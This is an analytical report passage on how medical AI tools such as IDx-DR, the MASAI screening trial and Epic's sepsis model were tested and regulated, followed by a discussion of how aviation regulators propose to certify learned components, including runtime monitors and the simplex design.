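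An almost identical version of the software had scored 97% on a laboratory collection of images. A clinic that relied on that figure would have expected the software to miss 3 of every 100 cases, but it missed 13. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to stricter grading, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. The software still compares well with doctors. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard.

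*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of the tool on 875 diabetic inpatients at a German hospital. The tool gave a result for only 63.4% of them, compared with 96.1% in the American trial. Staff in the American trial could retake poor photographs and use eye drops to widen the pupils, and almost a quarter of patients needed the drops. The German team allowed neither because it wanted to know how the tool would work with no eye doctor at hand.

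Patients with severe disease, who most needed a result, were less likely to get one. Examiners could not obtain a full set of images from 37% of those with severe disease in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. When the software produced a result, it understated the disease in 4.8% of cases and overstated it in 41.0%. A clinic that wants the trial's results therefore has to follow the trial's procedure as well as buy its software.

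### MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening

The IDx-DR trial measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight. MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, came closer to measuring what happens to patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. In the trial, software scored mammograms for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

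*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found after one screening has missed them and before the next is due. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and software can't reduce their number simply by flagging more women.

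There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI method "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%. The method passed, because the 95% range for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, making an 18% rise the worst plausible result. The range also includes 1, meaning no difference, so the 12% reduction in AusDoc's title is the best single estimate but could easily be due to chance.

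Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers that appeared either at the screening or in the interval after it, compared with 73.8% without AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers as 82 and 93. Together these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without:

82 × 0.805 ÷ 0.195 ≈ 338 and 93 × 0.738 ÷ 0.262 ≈ 262.

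Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. Only longer follow-up can distinguish the two kinds, which matters because women whose cancers would never have harmed them go through treatment for nothing.

The best-established benefit is that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the lighter workload did not lead to more false alarms. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for letting the software work alone.

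### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors find hard to recognise early. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, offered its customers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

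External validation means testing a medical model at sites and on patients that had no part in building it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, who had 38,455 hospital stays between them. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when the paper came out. Epic's information sheet had claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in the Michigan test it was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

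McNemar's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reported that the model identified patients at risk 63% of the time, which overstates its performance. The 63% is an AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. At the alert level the researchers tested, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. About 7% of stays involved sepsis, so 1,000 stays would include 70 cases. The model would catch 23 of them and raise alerts for 180 patients, of whom 157 did not have sepsis.

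The model was trained on poor labels. It counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for sepsis, but billing practices vary a lot, according to Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's warnings only repeated what they suspected. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers suspect that other inputs also reflected doctors' suspicions.

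Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, so like the pneumonia researchers' model, it was simple enough for people to read. A doctor who saw antibiotics among its inputs might have spotted the problem at once. But the model was proprietary, and a readable model protects patients only if people outside the company are free to read it and discuss what they find.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company pointed to a study at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system, where sepsis warnings had helped staff. Both findings can be true, because a weak warning may still speed up treatment for the patients it identifies.

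Epic also replaced the model, releasing a second version in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic said it began work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital can train it on its own records.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on the scores it produced in daily use for 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. To compare the sites, they found the score threshold for each site at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

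| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new model did better at every site than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures for the new model, 0.83 to 0.86, also held up this time. But the same score means very different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases.

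The last column leaves out patients whose sepsis began before the model could give a reliable score. In the first hour, it can do so only if the patient has had a blood count. Of 100 sepsis patients at Michigan, about 30 fell into this group. The model caught 60% of the other 70, or 42 of the original 100.

Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The researchers did not measure whether the warnings prevented deaths. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, almost three years after the better one became available.

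### Shortcut learning

A model that treats an antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis has learned a shortcut. It relies on something that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease itself. Networks that read images can learn shortcuts that no doctor would think of.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia, using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. The network's AUC was 0.93 on held-out X-rays from these two sources but only 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

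A program could score well on the first test just by recognising the hospital. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 20% of those without it. Suppose the program rates every Mount Sinai X-ray as high risk and every NIH one as low risk. If someone picks one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the program ranks them correctly when the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, which happens in 0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 73% of pairs. In about 25% both come from the same hospital and tie, and a tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore about

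0.73 + 0.25 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.86,

and the program has not examined a single lung. Zech and colleagues showed that a network could indeed tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, since each hospital uses its own.

In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found the same fault in networks meant to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Developers had hurriedly collected X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. The networks were nearly perfect on held-out images from those sources and much worse on images from elsewhere. To find out why, the researchers used heat maps and a second kind of network, which altered an X-ray until it looked typical of the other group. This network changed the text at the edge of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders,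 among other features.

External validation exposed both faults, which is the main argument for requiring it. But DeGrave and his colleagues warned that it won't catch a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. For example, if both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network can learn to recognise the machine and pass the test at both. They concluded that developers should have to examine what a network relies on before doctors use it. That is sound advice, though heat maps are too unreliable to be the only method.

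The designers of IDx-DR tried to prevent shortcuts by building separate detectors for particular signs of disease, such as bleeding, and another program to combine the results. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race, sex or site on its accuracy, although 198 cases are too few to detect a modest difference between groups.

### How many cleared devices have had a trial

Few tools have had tests like those of IDx-DR and MASAI. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted them in four steps:

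1. They listed every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, using its database and a catalogue from the American College of Radiology.
2. They searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for each device's name together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".
3. They collected the trial registration numbers in the FDA's public summaries of the devices, and checked them by hand.
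4. They looked for results and papers linked to each trial, and sorted the trials by their main outcome.

Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results and twelve had a peer-reviewed paper. The main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of the 34 trials, and a measure such as workflow in three. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome was patients' health, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. Companies sponsored 32 trials, and 25 trials enrolled 500 people or fewer.

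The figure of 34 is probably too low, because the researchers could find a trial only if the FDA's summary included its registration number. They appear to have missed MASAI, which tested the FDA-cleared Transpara but took place only in Sweden, since they list no trials held in a single country outside the United States. They acknowledge that they may also have missed unregistered studies and companies' unpublished tests. On the other hand, they describe the 34 trials as prospective, meaning that the data are collected after the study begins, but their table classes four as retrospective.

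Other methods give higher counts. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that a study of 521 devices found published prospective tests for 148 and randomised trials for only 22, or about one in 24. It found no published clinical validation for 226.

The figure of three can exclude well-tested devices. IDx-DR's trial, for example, would not qualify because its main outcome was accuracy. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) rightly stresses that a missing trial does not show a device to be unsafe or useless. Abulibdeh and colleagues also did not sort the devices by risk. Some only sharpen an image or measure an organ, and requiring a trial with deaths as the outcome would make little sense for those. A count limited to tools that can change a diagnosis would be more useful to a regulator.

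The study also had no comparison group of ordinary medical devices, many of which reach hospitals without trials too. It is good evidence that the public record is thin, but it can't show that AI devices are worse tested than others.

### What regulators ask for

#### Clearance by similarity

The record is thin partly because American rules seldom require more. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Of the 691 AI devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 (96.7%) took this route. A new kind of device with no equivalent on the market, such as IDx-DR, goes through the De Novo route, in which the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence and which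 only three of the 691 devices had.

Similarity can be a reasonable standard when the earlier device had good evidence behind it. But manufacturers may compare a new device with one that was itself compared with an older device, and Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in the evidence pass down the chain. Suppose reviewers accept a new tool if its sensitivity is at most 2 percentage points below the earlier one's. After five such steps, a tool's sensitivity could be 10 points below the original's without the tool failing any comparison. Reviewers clear some devices on similarity alone. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found no reported clinical testing for 22.8% of devices.

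None of these routes would have stopped Epic's first sepsis model, because Epic distributed it without FDA clearance. A stricter rule for cleared devices would not cover such software unless the FDA also required clearance for more types of software.

#### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer that retrains a cleared tool may need a new clearance from the FDA. To avoid this, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its first application. The plan states which changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new scanner, how it will test each one, and what test result it needs to go ahead. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

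This arrangement is better than the one for driverless cars in the United States, where regulators often learn that an update has failed only from incidents on the road. It still depends on a good test, so the plan should require testing each new version on fresh scans.

#### Testing generative AI as clinicians are tested

A chatbot that answers medical questions can't go through the kind of trial IDx-DR did, because people may ask it anything. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, which Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. The FDA paper grades risk on two scales, one running from giving information to acting without supervision and the other measuring how much harm a wrong output could do.

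The FDA suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. A device would first go through standard tests of its knowledge, safety and communication. Its maker would then have to confirm that it works in real or realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, this could mean testing it on past records, running it alongside doctors without affecting care, having it talk to actors who play patients, or conducting a randomised trial.

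Exam results are weaker evidence for software than for doctors. Examiners can test a medical student on a few hundred questions because a person who answers them well can usually handle similar cases. Software that answers them well may not be able to, because of shortcut learning, and it may also have seen the questions in training. Young doctors also spend years under supervision after their exams, so the second stage should count most in judging software.

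The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is released if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. This would be difficult when a device runs on another company's general-purpose model, because that company may change the model without the device maker's knowledge. The paper does not commit the FDA to anything, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

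#### Monitoring in hospitals

On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests medical equipment, announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in American hospitals. The FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices by then. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from a group of hospitals, publish the results in an online tool and test some devices in its own laboratory.

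Regulators could then see a problem such as Epic's without waiting for a university to investigate. But ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, and those that join may be better at managing software than others. Missed tumours will also take longer than false alarms to appear in the data.

#### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act counts AI as high-risk when it is part of a medical device that an independent body must assess. Manufacturers will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, use training and test data that represent the intended patients, keep logs, give users clear instructions, state how accurate the system is and make human oversight possible. The data requirement would address the fault that Zech and colleagues found, but none of these requirements calls for a randomised trial. The EU's medical device law already requires clinical evidence,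 but that evidence need not come from a randomised trial either.

The high-risk duties for such products were due to apply in August 2027. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, European hospitals that want these assurances will have to write them into their contracts.

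### When clearance should require a trial

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing devices in stages, as is done for drugs. Before clearance, a manufacturer would test its device on varied past data. Around the time of clearance, it would study the device's use with at least 500 patients in working clinics. After clearance, it would run a trial with at least 2,000 patients across several centres and measure their health.

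The first two stages are reasonable and would probably have exposed the faults in Epic's first model. The third is too small for many devices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, a trial needs in each group about

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

About one in ten hospital patients with sepsis dies. To show that a warning system cuts the death rate from 10% to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 sepsis patients in each group. In breast screening, they would expect about three interval cancers in a trial of 2,000 women. They would need about 590,000 women in each group to confirm the 12% reduction in these cancers that the MASAI trial suggested.

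If the FDA required proof that every device improves patients' health, it would keep many useful ones out of hospitals. For most devices it has to rely on accuracy, so it needs to know when better accuracy leads to better health. This is likely when a doctor can act on the finding and treatment works, as with diabetic eye disease. It is less likely when staff receive so many alerts that they ignore them, or when a tool finds tumours that would never have caused harm.

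Hospitals could test this at modest cost as they adopt new tools. If 40 hospitals planned to buy the same sepsis warning system, a regulator could draw lots to decide which 20 start this year and which 20 wait until next year. The waiting hospitals would provide a fair comparison. ECRI's system could collect the data, although its present plan has no comparison group. Regulators could repeat this for a few dozen tools of different kinds: alerts, tools that give scans a second reading, and systems that work without a doctor. Before each comparison, the manufacturer would publish the tool's accuracy at outside hospitals and predict its effect on patients.

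If nearly every AI tool that read scans accurately at outside hospitals also helped patients, the FDA could clear such tools on external validation alone. If a third of the accurate alert systems had no effect on deaths or increased them, the FDA should require a randomised trial before clearing another. Systems that work without a doctor should need a trial even if other tools don't, until enough of them have had their accuracy compared with their effect on patients, because nobody is there to catch their mistakes.

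## How aviation would approve learned systems

Aviation regulators mostly judge software by how engineers build it, while regulators of medical software mostly judge the finished tool by its results. Aviation regulators are now extending their method to learned components. Nobody can fully explain how a neural network finds runways in camera images, so these regulators have to decide whether strictly controlling its development and adding safeguards around it can replace an explanation.

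The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its method learning assurance. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, EASA defines this as planned work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and copes with new data. In a paper that Aviation Today (2021) quoted, EASA said the main challenge was to guarantee that training on samples would carry over to operation. The agency hoped to open the black box only "as much as practicable".

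### A runway finder, step by step

Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The steps resemble those of AMLAS, but EASA's feed into aviation's existing rules for software and hardware.

A learned system could help a small aircraft land by using a camera in its nose. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each picture, and ordinary code uses them to calculate whether the aircraft is too high, too low or off to one side. EASA studied a system of this kind with Daedalean, a Swiss company, in 2020. The figures below are invented.

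**Define the operational design domain.** The aid might work by day, in clear air, on paved runways at least 30 metres wide, from 3 km out. The engineers then derive what the network must do. Suppose the aid must place the aircraft within 10 metres of the centre line at 3 km, where each pixel covers about 1.7 metres. If other instruments give the heading exactly, the network may misplace the runway sideways by at most

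10 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 5.9 pixels.

The evidence is a list of conditions with limits, and a requirement in pixels that a reviewer can trace back to the aircraft.

**The engineers set data requirements.** If eight conditions matter, such as haze and the height of the sun, and the engineers divide each into four bands, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. Twenty pictures of each would total about 1.3 million. The engineers might instead cover only the 448 pairs of bands from different conditions, and argue that rarer combinations add little. They produce counts of pictures, records of how they checked the labels, and a justification for each gap.

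Developers train the network on the ground and keep its weights fixed afterwards. Their evidence is a record that links the raw pictures to each training run and to the exact network delivered. If the aid later misreads a runway, investigators can use this record to look for the cause in the data.

To verify the trained network, the engineers test it on runways that were not in its training data. Suppose it makes no mistakes on 5,000 pictures of 50 new runways. Pictures of the same runway are alike, so this is closer to 50 trials than to 5,000. By the rule of three, the network could still fail on up to 6% of runways. The engineers report the errors, the effects of disturbances such as blur, and a generalisation bound.

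To **verify the implementation**, the engineers run the same pictures through the trained version and the version on the aircraft's computer, which may store the weights with fewer digits. They have to show that the conversion did no harm. If it moves a corner by up to 0.3 pixels, they have to deduct that from the 5.9 pixels. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers can check this only after putting the software and the chip together. If the chip changes later, the engineers have to analyze again which tests to repeat.

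The maker monitors the network in use because its error rate may rise as airports repaint markings and lenses get scratched. A recorder stores the network's output, and the maker compares it with the aircraft's actual position. This gives a measured error rate to check against the one the maker predicted.

EASA also wants engineers to understand a model well enough to trace faults, and pilots to understand it well enough to use its advice sensibly. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps as one technique, but these are a weak choice given the tests in which some heat maps barely changed when researchers scrambled the network. When developers can't fully understand a model, EASA expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk. In principle, these measures can make up for missing understanding, to an extent that depends on the function.

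### The trouble with generalisation bounds

EASA's guidance calls for a quantified generalisation bound, but its studies have not found a useful one for a network like the runway finder. The 2020 study with Daedalean reviewed the known bounds and found them generally too loose for deep networks unless developers had unrealistic amounts of data. A second joint study, in 2021, focused on implementation and explainability.

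EASA then commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP from Airbus Protect, a French testing laboratory and a software company. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues) describes its experiments on three tasks: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, transcription of air traffic controllers' speech, and detection of dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. Some bounds on the gap between performance on training data and on new data were precise for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. Some measures based on the size of the weights even rated networks as worse when they did better on new data.

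The bounds therefore work best for small networks with a few meaningful inputs, where engineers need them least because they can also test the network densely or check it by formal proof. The bounds help less with networks that read camera pictures, where engineers need them more.

The project also tried to measure whether a dataset is complete and representative. The researchers identified more than 15 factors that affect this, but no tool they tested could isolate even a few of them. Nobody can measure what fraction of the world a dataset covers without already knowing the extent of the world. Experts still have to judge the data, so the 448 pairs in the runway example would be a reasoned choice rather than a measurement.

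Galibert and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including statistical tests, simulation, conformal prediction and a study of the errors. They question what 95% accuracy means if nobody has examined the other 5%. If the runway finder's 5% error rate were spread evenly over all pictures, it might do little harm, because the system would usually get the next picture right. But if the errors were concentrated on runways with worn markings, they could mislead a pilot throughout the descent.

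### Monitors and the simplex design

A runtime monitor can make some of the learned component's errors harmless. In the simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally flies the aircraft. The monitor switches to a simple controller, which engineers have verified by conventional means, before the complex one can put the aircraft in a state from which it could not recover.

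#### Where it works

Suppose a learned controller flies a drone that must stay below 120 metres. The drone climbs at up to 6 metres per second. The backup needs half a second to take over and then slows the climb by 2 metres per second every second, so before it stops climbing the drone can rise another

6 × 0.5 + 6² ÷ (2 × 2) = 12 metres.

If the altimeter can be wrong by 3 metres, the monitor must switch at 120 − 12 − 3 = 105 metres. The drone then stays below 120 metres whatever the network does, as long as the altimeter, the monitor and the backup work. However, the learned controller can't use the top 15 metres.

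The monitor also makes rare failures easier to quantify. If the network would break the limit once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor or backup fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, the drone exceeds 120 metres once in 10 million hours. Engineers can estimate the network's failure rate from ordinary flight tests, and they know how to certify the monitor and backup.

The US Air Force uses a similar arrangement with human pilots. A system on its F-16s compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. It works without a theory of how a pilot thinks, and it has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness.

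#### Where it does not

If the runway finder mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, the aircraft can still descend at the right speed and angle and stay within every simple limit. To detect the error, the monitor would have to locate the runway, which is the task the engineers gave to the network because they couldn't write rules for it.

Human pilots make this mistake too. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew at San Francisco lined up to land on a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and came within about 60 feet of the ground before climbing away.

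A second network that uses the same image is of limited help. If the first mistakes a taxiway for a runway once in 1,000 approaches and the second repeats half of those mistakes, the pair fails once in 2,000 approaches. Multiplying the two networks' error rates, as in the drone example, would give a figure that is far too low. Boniol and colleagues' taxiing example had this weakness because two of its components relied on one camera.

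Simple checks catch some errors. The runway's four corners must form a plausible shape and move smoothly from one picture to the next. But a taxiway mistaken for a runway passes both checks. The engineers could instead compare the network's answer with satellite navigation and a surveyed map of runways, and have the aircraft climb away if they disagree. This is a good monitor because it doesn't depend on the camera. However, an operator may want the camera for days when satellite signals are jammed, and the monitor won't work on those days.

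Cars have the same problem. A monitor can keep a car below a speed limit without recognising the objects around it, but it can't brake for a pedestrian the detector has missed unless another sensor detects her.

### What EASA has proposed

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how much the person does. The runway examples are this report's own.

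| Level | What the system does | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts recordings of past landings |
| 1 | Helps a person to perceive, analyse or decide | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Steers the approach under the pilot's supervision |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Lands a drone with nobody watching |

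Aviation already sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no effect on safety). A system can rank low on one of the two scales and high on the other. A display that only advises the pilot is Level 1, but if she relies on it in fog, a wrong outline could kill everyone on board.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first refuse learned components at levels A and B. It will also accept only offline supervised learning, in which developers train a network on labelled examples and then freeze it. Developers may not treat a learned component as less critical just because it is part of a larger system. They therefore cannot use the simplex design to put a learned controller into a level A function and rely on the backup to justify a lower level for the network. This rule is stricter than the drone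 example seems to require. It makes more sense for perception, where the independence of the backup is often doubtful.

In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of meeting them. AIN (2025) reported that the proposal covers data-driven AI. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that it prepares the industry for rules on Levels 1 and 2. The group that helped draft it included Boeing, Amazon and the FAA. Comments closed on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's list of consultations.

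The proposal is general. EASA planned to issue a second one in 2026 to carry it into the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA was moving towards requirements of this kind. In its paper for Asia and the Pacific that month, EASA listed the first proposal among its recent work but no second one. The AI Act will not fill the gap directly, because it leaves civil aviation largely to aviation law (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

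Until the rules exist, EASA handles applications case by case, using special conditions based on its guidance. The current guidance dates from March 2024, and EASA describes its objectives as usable but not definitive. EASA published a proposed new edition in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new edition would extend the guidance to Level 3 systems, to symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules) and to reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error).

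### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA started with particular products instead of general guidance. Its 2024 roadmap tells applicants to use existing rules unless those are clearly inadequate, and to begin with functions that can do little harm. It separates "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The FAA's first approvals will cover only learned systems.

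The leading example is a function from Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft electronics, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, and a failure would have only minor effects (level D). The function uses a compact neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the data and training, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the document it uses to settle novel questions in a project.

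This is real progress, but the function is close to the easiest case. Because the network imitates an existing algorithm, Collins can presumably calculate the right answer for as many test inputs as it likes. The makers of a runway finder use a network because they have no such algorithm.

Aircraft makers want one process that both authorities accept, because certifying everything twice could make learned components too expensive to use. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States has been writing it as ED-324/ARP6983. The first edition, due in mid-2026, covers offline supervised learning at levels C and D. The committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The edition's publication is unconfirmed, and EASA's September 2026 account of its approach does not mention it.

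EASA worried that the draft standard would come too late for its own rules. The FAA objected that the standard concentrates on the development process when it should evaluate the system installed in the aircraft. The FAA wants applicants to show how closely the finished network's outputs match the expected ones, what error to expect in use and with what confidence, how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs, how the network behaves outside its domain, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

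### What has been approved

The Collins issue paper sets out an agreed method for approving one advisory function. It is not evidence that a learned component can safely control an aircraft, nor does it by itself show that airliners are flying with the network. EASA expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, but the activities it listed in September 2026 are guidance, proposals and research, and include no approved product. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* likewise describes AI as supporting airline operations but not yet flying the aircraft. Neither authority appears to have approved a learned function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

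### Does diligence imply a low failure rate?

A developer can complete every step of learning assurance and still not know how often the network will fail. Careful records show that the engineers were diligent, but they don't establish that the runway finder makes fewer than one dangerous error in 100,000 approaches. A limit for major failures would require roughly that error rate if the aircraft lands once an hour. By the rule of three, testing that claim would take 300,000 independent approaches without an error.

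Defenders reply that software certification has always worked this way. Nobody measures a failure rate of one in a billion per hour for a flight computer either, and airliners have an excellent safety record.

The reply is right about the history, but the comparison favours conventional software. Tracing code to detailed requirements has a good chance of exposing a missing or extra function, and engineers can't trace a network's weights in that way. But conventional certification is weakest where the requirements themselves are wrong. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, the flight-control software broadly followed its designers' specification, which let it push the nose down based on readings from one sensor.

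Second, learning assurance lacks the decades of use that have earned the conventional process some trust. Littlewood and Strigini's formula estimates a development method's chance of success from its past successes, and it gives an untried method only an even chance.

The FAA's demand for evidence about the finished network is therefore reasonable, and it should apply most strictly to perception. Good process evidence seems enough for an advisory function like the Collins one, or for a controller inside limits that an independent monitor enforces, because safety doesn't depend on the network being right. The pilot is a safeguard only if she can check the advice, and in fog she can't check a runway outline by looking out of the window. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

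### A test of the process itself

Regulators could test whether companies that follow learning assurance more closely build more reliable networks. Ten companies would each build a network to locate runways in video and state the error rate they expected. Independent assessors would grade how well each company had followed learning assurance, without seeing how its network performed. Airliners would then carry cameras on approaches where a radio landing system already gives the true position, and all ten networks would process the same video without influencing the flight. Two hundred aircraft, each landing five times a day, would provide 300,000 approaches in 300 days.

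If companies with high grades had far fewer errors, and their predictions were about right, regulators would have a reason to use process evidence when estimating a failure rate. If the grades had no relation to the errors, regulators should approve perception systems only on measured results and independent safeguards. With only ten companies, the relation would have to be strong to be convincing. Because the aircraft would keep returning to the same few hundred runways, the organisers would have to report results separately for runways absent from the training data.

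The same recordings could test the monitors. The organisers would check whether the proposed monitor would have caught each error, and whether the monitor and the network failed together more often than chance predicts. A monitor that caught nearly all the errors, including those involving taxiways, would be a strong argument for relaxing EASA's ban at level B. No such trial could make the same case for level A, because no fleet can record enough approaches to measure a rate of one failure in a billion hours.
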